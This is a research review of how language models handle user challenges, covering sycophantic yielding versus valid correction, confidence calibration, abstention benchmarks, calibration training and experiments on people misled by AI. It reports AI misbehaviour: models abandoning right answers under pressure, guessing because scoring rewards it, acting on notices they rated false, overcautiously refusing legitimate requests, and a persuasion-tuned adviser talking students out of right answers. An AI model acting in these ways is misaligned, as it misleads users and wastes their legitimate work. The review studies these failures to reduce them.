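
On ARC, Qwen3-4B repairs 49.6% of its wrong answers when challenged and abandons 3.6% of its right ones, so its break-even accuracy a* is 49.6/53.2, or 93.2%. It first answered 859 of 1,000 questions correctly, which is below break-even. After the challenge, it had repaired about 70 wrong answers and abandoned about 31 right ones, a net gain of 39. OLMo-2-7B's break-even accuracy is 36.8/49.6, or 74.2%, and its first answers were right 76.6% of the time, which is above break-even. On 500 questions, it repaired about 43 wrong answers and abandoned about 49 right ones, a net loss small enough to be chance.

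The more accurate a model already is, the more accuracy it can lose when a user challenges every answer. With Qwen3-4B's ARC rates, a model that was right 96% of the time would become less accurate. But real users presumably challenge wrong answers more often than right ones, in which case *a* should be the accuracy of the challenged answers only. If users challenged half of that model's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, they would challenge 20 wrong answers and 96 right ones out of every 1,000 answers. Then *a* would be about 83%, and the challenges would again raise accuracy.

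The rule also counts every answer equally. If the assistant has contradicted a user, repairing a wrong answer withdraws a false correction, while abandoning a right one withdraws a true correction. The earlier chat example assumed that a false correction does four times as much harm as a true one does good. On that assumption, each repair counts four times as much as each abandoned right answer, and Qwen3-4B's break-even accuracy on ARC rises from 93.2% to about 98.2%. An assistant that reconsiders properly when challenged can therefore lose some right answers and still do more good than harm by reconsidering.

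### Naming the right answer

Reconsidering an answer probably helps more than usual on multiple-choice questions, because the right answer is among the options. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) used trivia questions without options, and the result was much worse. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 119 of 200 questions correctly. After a bare challenge, it abandoned 71 of those answers and corrected only 12 of the other 81. By Lee's rule, its break-even accuracy was about 20%, far below its actual 59.5%. Tran also asked for brief answers, which gave the model less room to reason.

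Qwen2.5-7B corrected 57 of its 81 errors when the user named the right answer without saying that the model was wrong. It also abandoned 77 of its 119 right answers when the user named a plausible wrong answer in the same way. It accepted 70% of true statements and 65% of false ones, so a tester who looked only at the first figure would mistakenly conclude that the model was good at accepting correction.

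Asking the question three more times repaired two of the 81 errors, and asking it in a fresh chat repaired none. Offering the model a way to abstain also repaired none. It abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of the ones it had been getting right. Across four models, a retrieved sentence repaired 67% to 76% of such persistent errors when it contained the right answer, and at most 12% when it did not.

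Lee's advice to give models room to reason is therefore less useful when their knowledge is outdated. A model can rework a physics problem, but it can't deduce that a player transferred after its training cutoff. At best, it can recognize that a transfer is possible and look it up. A user who says "Real Madrid signed him in the summer" gives the model the missing fact, while one who asks "Are you sure?" adds no information about the transfer.

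### Clinging to an answer and overreacting to criticism

The same model can resist correction in one exchange and give in too easily in another. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found two opposing biases that help explain this. They asked models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 12B, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then gave the model advice from an invented second language model, choosing both the adviser's answer and its stated accuracy. In half the trials, they hid the model's own first answer from it.

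Showing Gemma its first answer made it less likely to change that answer. Over all the trials, it changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the advice opposed its answer, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. Gemma was not simply copying the answer it saw, since it changed the answer 74.5% of the time in an easier task where the researchers had replaced its answer with a wrong one.

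Gemma also gave opposing advice far too much weight. Suppose it is 80% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other latitude. By Bayes' rule, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, so the model should still be 63% confident and keep its answer. When its own answer was hidden, Gemma's average shift in response to opposing advice was about 2.6 times the Bayesian shift. A shift that large would lower its confidence from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch. Gemma gave nearly the right weight to advice that agreed with it. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than chance on a two-way question, Gemma usually switched if its initial confidence was below 77%.

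An assistant in a chat normally sees what it said earlier, so both biases are at work when the quiz writer objects. They can roughly cancel on average, and Gemma was only slightly overconfident after opposing advice when its answer was visible. This doesn't help an individual user much, because neither bias depends on who is right. Kumaran and colleagues also found the tendency to stick to an earlier answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview, both now old models. The advice in their tests came from another model with a stated accuracy, so models may respond differently to people.

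### What the replies sound like

A user who is right also needs to be able to tell whether the assistant has accepted her correction. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) sorted 32,340 replies that 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, gave when challenged. They distinguished six kinds of challenge, from "That's completely false" to doubts about the model's right to give advice. They labeled each reply separately for what happened to the claim, how the model treated the user, whose authority the reply relied on, and what support it offered.

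The models validated the user in 85% of replies, by apologising, praising her or siding with her, but they kept their original claim unchanged in 65%. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those repeated the original claim. So even if the assistant apologises and tells the quiz writer she is right, she should still check which club it has put in the quiz.

About 96% of the first answers to the factual questions were right, and the scripted users objected regardless, so keeping the claim was usually correct. The results are therefore good evidence of how models reply to objections, but weak evidence of whether they change their answers when they should. Models also reacted to the same objection in opposite ways. After a flat denial of a fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 23 points more often than its own average, while DeepSeek 7B kept its claim 25 points less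 often than its own. Asking for a source tended to make models keep their claims slightly more often.

Assistants already let many false statements pass, which is a reason for caution about making them more yielding. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), simulated students and professors asked seven models for search terms or academic papers on a false statement. The models objected in 65.3% of their replies, so about a third of the time they didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. In 29.4% of all replies, the objection was mixed with praise or confirmation.

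Those objections were easy to miss. English-speaking participants rated the false statement as inaccurate only 28.7% of the time after reading a model's indirect objection, compared with 46.7% after a direct one, such as "is false". Starting the model's reply with "Wait a minute" produced more objections, but in some cases it also led models to object to true statements.

### Whether a model can resist pressure and still accept correction

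A model can tell a right correction from a wrong one, at least on some questions. Tran put the same objections to Microsoft's Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, naming the right answer in some and a plausible wrong one in others. Phi-4 corrected 50 of its roughly 60 wrong answers and gave up only 8 of its roughly 140 right ones. The wording gave no clue as to which user was right, so Phi-4 must have used what it had learned about the subject. It may have partly learned the right answers and recognised them when a user gave them, which would not help with a fact that is new to the model.

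Training a model to behave this way is harder. Ma and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply from each pair it is shown. In one version, the favoured reply kept a right answer under pressure. On the true-or-false claims, this cut Llama-3.1's yielding by 32.9 points, but it also cut valid updating by 53.7 points with a reference note and by 48.9 points when the note was the user's own claim. Before training, the model had used about 80% of the reference notes on similar questions, so the training removed most of its valid updating from them.

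This was the worst case. By contrast, on the questions about lesser-known people and places, the same training made Llama-3.1 yield 41.9 points less and update about 10 points more. Overall, training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 it also worsened valid updating on at least one measure. Training only for updating often increased yielding. On the mathematics problems, it raised Llama-3.1's use of reference notes by 15.0 points and its yielding by 11.7.

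An obvious remedy, training for both at once, improved every measure in nine of the 16 combinations. In the other seven, some measures improved and others got worse. Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded to begin with, was the hardest to improve, and joint training made it yield more on three of the four datasets. The results are mixed but clearly better than those from training against pressure alone, which suggests that developers should at least train on examples of users who are right.

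One reason for the trade-off may be that yielding to pressure and updating on evidence rely on some of the same internal mechanisms. Ma and colleagues listed the 50 neurons (small computing units) in each model that contributed most to yielding and the 50 that contributed most to updating. On the misconceptions, 32 to 45 neurons appeared in both lists, while chance would produce almost no overlap. They also found that pressure and evidence shifted a model's internal state in similar directions. However, both analyses compared a follow-up message with no follow-up, so part of the similarity may come from receiving any second message. Lee withdrew a similar measurement of direction after finding that randomly shuffled labels gave scores just as high.

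Shapira and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they changed the models and measured the effects. In two open-weight models, they set 1,000 weights to zero, choosing the weights using only examples of sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, even when the sources were right. Performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. When the researchers chose the weights again using only examples with credible sources, about a third were the same. The two behaviours therefore depend on some of the same weights but not all, so a method might be able to change one behaviour more than the other.

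Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading assistants, and Lee ran his in compressed form on a laptop. Larger models might weigh reasons better, but Shapira and colleagues found much the same pattern in four frontier models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong, so Opus 5, which looks excellent on a test of sycophancy, also rejected many good corrections. Instructions not to defer to the user lowered both rates, even though they didn't mention sources. None of this shows what a frontier model does when a user pastes in proof of an event after the model's training cutoff, which is the case that matters most for the quiz writer.

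Lee's results suggest that time to think helps separate a model's tendency to correct wrong answers from its tendency to abandon right ones. He trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. When replies were cut short, the classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, as if there were a single tendency to change answers. With full replies, adding the classifier to the model's initial confidence did not improve predictions of which right answers it would abandon.

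Lee also tried to control the behaviour by altering Qwen3-4B's internal activity to push it towards keeping its first answer. When the model could not reason before answering, a strong push reduced abandoned answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced repairs from 13.8% to 1.5%. He then applied the push only where a classifier judged the first answer to be right, and in some versions he also pushed the other way on the rest. This gained at most 0.4 points of accuracy, compared with the 6.9 points that perfect knowledge of which first answers were right would have gained. The classifier scored a right answer above a wrong one about 81% of the time, which was not accurate enough to choose when to apply the push.

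## How well an assistant's confidence tracks whether it is right

A rule that an assistant should contradict users only when it is confident depends on its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is where Lee's classifier fell short. If the assistant is as sure of Silva's old club as of the boiling point of water, no confidence threshold will let it correct people about water without also wrongly correcting the quiz writer.

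### Reading and scoring confidence

Researchers can estimate a language model's confidence in several ways. They can ask it to state its confidence as a number with its answer, or look up the probabilities it gave to the words of the answer. They can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Or they can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

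Stated confidence, word probabilities and agreement between repeated answers can all mislead. Stated confidence bunches near the top of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics questions from three open-weight models, and fewer than 5% came with a stated confidence below 50%. Wrong answers also got high numbers. Word probabilities are inflated in models that reason before answering, because the model has usually settled on its answer by the time it writes it down. Checking whether repeated answers agree exposes some invented facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates. But this check would do little to expose an outdated fact, which a model may repeat every time.

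Two measures are standard for judging the resulting figures. Suppose assistants A, B and C answer the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 (80%) | 0 points |
| B | 99% | 50 | 50 (100%) | 1 point |
| B | 90% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 30 points |
| C | 99% | 50 | 50 (100%) | 1 point |
| C | 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 0 points |

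*Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by stated confidence, with larger groups given more weight. It is zero for A, 0.155 for B and 0.005 for C.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5 on average. B has 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,000 of them and ties in 600, so B's AUROC is 1,300/1,600, or 0.81, which is about what Lee's classifier scored. C's AUROC is the same, and A's is 0.5.

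So A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to speak. Wang and colleagues also point out that this can happen. B is overconfident, but a developer who noticed could turn it into C by relabelling its 90% as 60%. Relabelling would not help A. With the 80% threshold from the earlier chat example, B would stand by all 100 answers, including the 20 wrong ones, while C would stand by only the 50 that are right.

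### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns from a huge body of text that includes facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they argue, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" about these, but most tests don't reward that answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

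Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the remaining 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets four right. If each correct answer earns one point and every other response earns none, the first scores 60 and the second 64, so a developer who trains for high scores will end up with a model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose a marking scheme with a confidence target t, in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), and "I don't know" scores zero. If a model has a chance q of being right, its expected score from answering is q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t), which simplifies to (q − t)/(1 − t).

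| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 70% | +0.70 | +0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, even when the model has only a 30% chance of being right. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the guesser in the example scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, while the honest model still scores 60. Some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT.

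Human ratings are probably a cause too, alongside exam marking. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and that a model trained on their ratings learns to sound sure.

The argument applies better to the invented railway station than to Silva. Penalizing wrong guesses should discourage a model from making up an opening date, but it would make the model doubt that Silva plays for Manchester City only if the test included facts that had changed since the model learned them.

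### How often current models answer when they should abstain

The most recent public figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark in which models answer factual questions from memory in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. A model that answers wrongly 30 times and declines 70 times has a rate of 30%.

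Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (revised October 2026) gives Gemini 4 Argon the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of all questions right. The benchmark also reports a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Carbon leads with 54, and Fable 5.1 has 46. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025).

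If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Carbon must have got about 59% right and 5% wrong. So when Carbon gave a full answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 got more questions right overall. Argon's net score is outside the top three, so it can't have got more than about half of the questions right, and it declined nearly all the rest.

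The net score deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. At the 80% threshold from the chat example, a wrong answer would lose four points. Carbon would then score about 40 and Fable 5.1 about −20, which is worse than a model that never answered. A model's leaderboard rank is therefore weak evidence of how safely it can be trusted to correct users' mistakes.

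Higher-scoring models don't always abstain more often. Claude Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than its predecessor's, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that it also answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) similarly attributed Fable 5's record score in June to its accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate.

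Some questions have no good answer because they are vague or rest on a false premise. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri (2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on 20 datasets of such questions, some involving outdated information. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones, and training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) suggests that the failure is partly one of expression, since reasoning models' internal states reflected that a problem could not be solved, but their answers still omitted this. Both studies predate the models in the October figures, and Argon's 4% shows that a developer can now get a model to decline to answer, at least on simple factual questions.

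Like LLMLagBench, these benchmarks don't include a user who makes a claim, so they can't measure how often an assistant wrongly corrects a user.

### Training a model to know when it is right

Ordinary training for reasoning gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced RLCR, which also has the model state a confidence c and subtracts a penalty called the *Brier score*, which is (c − 1)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. A model with a 70% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.40 if it states 100% confidence and 0.49 if it states 70%, which is the highest average it can get.

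With the Brier score, a model gains nothing by avoiding the penalty through answers it knows are wrong and says are wrong. An honest model with a chance p of being right scores p² on average, which is always more than the zero it would get for a deliberate error. Some other penalties can make deliberate errors the better choice. With the logarithmic score, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches certainty, an honest model with a 30% chance of being right scores about −0.31 on average and would do better to be wrong on purpose.

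Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so the model would often have to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

| Source of the confidence figure | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
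|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after right-or-wrong training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Word probabilities | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Separate model trained to judge answers | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards got 63% of the HotpotQA questions right. With a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, it must have claimed near certainty about almost every answer, as the argument about exams predicts. RLCR removed almost all of that calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other tests it lost no accuracy, but its confidence was still off by 21 points on average. That is a large error, because in the earlier Bayesian example five points was enough to make an assistant disregard nearly everything the user told it.

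Later work has found RLCR hard to reproduce in some settings. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an RLCR-style run on a 14-billion-parameter model in which average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The runs were only lightly tuned. Fine-tuning the model on confidence figures derived from a probe worked better, reducing calibration error to 0.031 on the kind of questions used in training.

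Wang and colleagues explain that this sort of training can reinforce only the confidence levels that a model tries. A model that nearly always states 95% almost never tries 40%, even when 40% would receive a higher reward, so its stated confidence changes little. After RLCR, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

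Their remedy is to teach the model to use the whole confidence scale before RLCR. They sampled 50 answers to each training question and gave each answer a target halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score of 0 (wrong) or 1 (right). If 30 of the 50 were right, a right answer got a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. The model then trained on an equal number of examples for each target value. When RLCR followed this preparation, calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions, and accuracy rose slightly. Without RLCR, the preparation improved calibration on general questions but made confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.61.

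Calibration also depends on the reward used in training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that some newer rewards do not necessarily make honest confidence the best policy. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right 70% of the time then gets an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% confidence, but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

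Another approach trains the model to follow a confidence target like the one Kalai and colleagues propose, instead of stating its confidence as a number. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* attributes the earlier method's failure to a routine training step. The model answers each question several times, and the software rescales the rewards so that every group of answers has the same spread. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, a penalty of 9 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The paper's method, RLEC, omits the rescaling and limits the largest penalties in another way. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that a small model trained with RLEC declined rose from 19% to 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The model lost little general ability.

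On a hard mathematics competition, the larger of the two models trained with RLEC met every target on average, but on obscure facts it fell short by an average of 37 points. A model that is right 9% of the time whatever the target would fall short by about as much. The RLEC model declined more often when the target was higher, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. This weakness matters for corrections because many of them concern remembered facts. A false memory may give a model no sign that it is wrong, unlike a proof that isn't working.

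These methods were also tried on fairly small open-weight models, and the confidence levels that models state can be coarse. One model trained with RLCR gave its confidence only in tenths, so it could not have expressed the difference between 95% and 99%. In some of the earlier examples, that difference determined whether the assistant contradicted the user.

### When the facts change after training

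An assistant's calibration can get worse without any change in the model. Suppose an assistant is 95% confident about which club each of 1,000 footballers plays for, and it is right about 950 of them on the day its training data ends. If a tenth of those 950 players change clubs in the next six months, it will be right about only 855. Its accuracy will have fallen to 85.5%, while its confidence will still be 95%.

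Confidence also becomes worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The assistant was as confident in the 95 facts that had changed as in the 855 that had not, so raising the confidence threshold would remove both at the same rate. Only other knowledge would help, such as today's date and how often players change clubs. An assistant could use this to lower its confidence about every player's current club without lowering its confidence about the boiling point of water.

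It is unknown whether calibration training encourages a model to account for facts that may have changed since it was trained. Damani and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and the RLEC paper tested their models on mathematics, science, general knowledge and reading, but not on any benchmark built from facts that had changed since training. The training questions have fixed answers, so they reward a model for judging how well it remembers and give it little incentive to consider whether an answer is out of date. The error of about 20 points that remains on unfamiliar kinds of question is also a reason to expect little from calibration training here.

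### Doubt that does not restrain action

Accurate confidence figures would protect users only if the assistant acted on them. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, tested this with 196 false notices, such as a request for login details or an announcement that a meeting had moved, each paired with a legitimate notice. Five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked them to act on it with simulated tools for payments, messages, web forms and calendars.

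| | Acted on false notice, no rating asked | Acted, rating asked first | Acted after rating it 3 or lower | Acted, with a warning | Acted on genuine notice, no warning | Acted on genuine notice, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
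| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Even the most careful model acted on more than a quarter of the notices it had just rated untrustworthy. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every request for a payment or login details, but it acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules, places and procedures, which it had rated 1.7 on average. It seems to have responded more to whether an action looked dangerous than to whether it believed the notice.

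Other versions of the experiment gave similar results. Rewriting notices to look more like scams lowered their credibility by about one point out of seven but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. When the user forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, without requesting the action, harmful actions fell by nearly half and legitimate ones fell by a similar proportion.

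The models acted partly because the user had asked them to, and some of this may be defensible, since they often had no way to check whether a meeting had really moved. The scoring also did not separate models that acted silently from those that acted and added a warning. Four of the five models were small or old. Still, an assistant that writes that the coastal line may have reopened and then books the bus would be doing much the same thing, and developers should not count on an assistant's stated doubt to stop it from acting.

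The models acted on false notices 15 percentage points less often on average when they were asked to rate the notice first. Training two of the models on examples of false and genuine notices had a larger effect. On real scam messages and false claims, the rate of harmful actions fell from 78% to 27% for Llama and from 87% to 16% for Gemma-2-9B, although Gemma also completed fewer legitimate requests. Much of this protection depended on the rating. When the researchers left it out, the rates after training were 71% for Llama and 44% for Gemma.

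### Requiring a check before any contradiction

A developer could instead require the assistant to look something up before it contradicts a user, however sure it is. The disagreement, which is visible in the conversation, would then trigger the search, so overconfidence couldn't prevent it. Under a rule such as "search when confidence is below 90%", the assistant with the outdated football facts would never search.

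Suppose an assistant disagrees with 1,000 users, states 95% confidence each time, and is right 800 times. As before, a true correction scores 1, a false one scores −4, and each search subtracts 0.1. Suppose also that a search finds the right answer 90% of the time, and that the assistant contradicts the user only if the search supports its view.

| | True corrections | False corrections | Total value |
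|---|---|---|---|
| Right 800 times, no check | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Right 800 times, check required | 720 | 20 | 540 |
| Right 990 times, no check | 990 | 10 | 950 |
| Right 990 times, check required | 891 | 1 | 787 |

The check is well worth making for the first assistant and wasteful for the second. Changed facts are harder to look up because outdated pages stay online. But even if the search wrongly supported the first assistant in half of the 200 cases where the user was right, the total would still be 220, better than not checking. Both assistants might state 95% confidence, so the decision to check can't rest on that number alone, but it can rest on the subject. Club membership, prices, office-holders and drug labels change, unlike the boiling point of ethanol. A developer could measure how often the assistant is right about each subject and require a search where its accuracy is low.

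A web search can't settle some disagreements. Kalai and colleagues note that it may not fix a miscalculation, which is better checked by redoing the calculation. No web page explains why the programmer started her search from zero, so the assistant has to ask her. Kalai and colleagues also point out that right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. An assistant trained that way may run the required search, find nothing and contradict the user anyway. The rule therefore has to let the assistant report what it remembers and the date of that information when a search fails, but not say that the user is wrong.

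The results on false notices suggest enforcing such a rule in the software around the model when the assistant is about to take an action. A written instruction to be careful made Gemini-3.6-Flash refuse about half of the legitimate requests and barely affected Qwen3-14B. A program that holds back the quiz email until the assistant has opened a current page about the transfer does not depend on how the model responds to warnings, but the model still has to read the page correctly.

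## Experiments with people: what a false correction does to someone who was right

The earlier chat example set the harm of a false correction at four times the benefit of a true one, but that ratio was invented. Much of the real harm depends on whether the user believes the assistant. The quiz writer loses a few seconds if she ignores the remark about Manchester City, but if she believes it, she replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Experiments can measure how often people do that.

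### Counting the people a correction helps

How often people follow wrong advice means little by itself, because the same willingness to listen lets them benefit from true corrections. A fair test needs two rates from the same study: how often people with a right answer give it up when the assistant wrongly contradicts them, and how often people with a wrong answer drop it when the assistant rightly contradicts them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) separates these two kinds of switch, calling the first overtrust and the second warranted trust.

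Both rates affect the cost rule. Suppose a correction does good or harm only if the user believes it. Let g be the share of mistaken users who accept a true correction, and f the share of correct users who accept a false one. Correcting is then worthwhile when pgB is larger than (1 − p)fC, which rearranges to:

p > fC / (gB + fC)

If g and f are equal, they cancel out, so with B = 1 and C = 4 the threshold is 80% however persuasive the assistant is. The threshold falls only if people resist false corrections better than true ones.

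In the clearest design, people answer a question, the AI disputes their answer, and they answer again. Many studies instead compare a group that gets advice with one that doesn't, which shows only the net change. Others compare wrong advice with right advice. This makes the harm look larger, because right advice improves the baseline results.

### Two early experiments with ChatGPT

For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,159 Americans and showed them the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within both sets of participants, one group saw only the headlines, a second also saw ChatGPT's opinion of each one, a third could choose whether to see that opinion, and a fourth saw fact-checks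 written by people.

ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but it also labelled four of the 20 true ones false and gave unsure answers on another 13. The true headlines were more recent, so they were less likely to be in its training data. Belief in the four mislabelled headlines was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who had to see ChatGPT's opinion than among those who saw only the headlines. If 60% of people would otherwise have believed such a headline (an invented figure), seeing the opinion would have stopped about one in five of them from believing it.

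The false corrections measurably changed what people believed, but DeVerna and colleagues report no significant fall in belief for the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT labelled correctly. Fact-checks written by people, which stated plainly whether each headline was true, raised belief in true headlines by 15.63 points.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 online workers claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Each worker judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help. ChatGPT's explanations, based on Wikipedia passages, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

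| Help given | Workers' accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Workers' accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Per 100 claims, the explanations added about 20 right answers and removed about three, a net gain of about 17. If each lost answer does four times as much harm as each gained answer does good, the net benefit falls to about 8. The passages alone added about 15 right answers and didn't lower accuracy in either column. Workers took two and a half minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with the explanations.

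Both experiments used GPT-3.5. Luna's results in Walters and colleagues' test suggest that assistants with search now make far fewer mistakes of this kind. But the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. When Si and colleagues' workers rightly rejected a wrong explanation, their most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called it false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then explained that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx. Newer models presumably contradict themselves less often, so users are less likely to get this warning.

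### Talking people out of answers they were sure of

Most participants know little about a headline or an obscure claim. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens to people who are right and confident. They asked students 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and recorded how sure the students were of each answer. An AI adviser then discussed five of the questions with each student.

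In the third experiment, with 420 participants, the adviser always used the last round to dispute the correct answer the student was most confident in. Students were 95% sure of these answers on average. After a conversation of up to five minutes, 42% switched to the wrong answer. Other students saw only one line naming the wrong answer as correct, and 17% of them switched.

The adviser had been right in all four earlier rounds for half of the students and wrong in all four for the rest. Some students learned the correct answer after each round, while others got no feedback.

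| | Gave up a right answer after a conversation | Gave it up after a one-line hint |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, adviser right so far | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, adviser wrong so far | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, adviser right so far | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, adviser wrong so far | 48% | 16% |

Feedback taught students to distrust a bad adviser, but it also made them much more likely to accept a good adviser's mistakes. Similarly, a user who finds an assistant reliable about grammar, history and chemistry may then believe its outdated claim about a transfer that took place after its training cutoff. Without feedback, students relied on the two advisers about equally (the difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant). Users often ask about things they can't easily verify, so many of them will also lack feedback.

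The fair comparison comes from the first round of the first two experiments, when the adviser had no track record yet and discussed only questions on which students were very confident. It persuaded 84% of the students who were wrong when it argued for the truth, and 57% of those who were right when it argued for a falsehood. Under the modified cost rule, these rates lower the threshold from 80% to about 73%.

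This advantage for the truth disappeared in the last round of the first experiment, when students were unsure, with an average confidence of only 21% in their own answers. The adviser persuaded 76% of them when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The threshold is then about 81%. So people who were right had some protection if they were also confident, but a user who remembers a transfer correctly but is unsure of it may have almost none.

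These rates are probably higher than an ordinary assistant would produce. Jones and colleagues told the model, GPT-4.5, to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. An assistant that has an outdated fact in memory might mention it once and drop the subject if the user objected. But the instructions warned students that the adviser might not always be correct, and many still gave up answers they had been nearly certain of.

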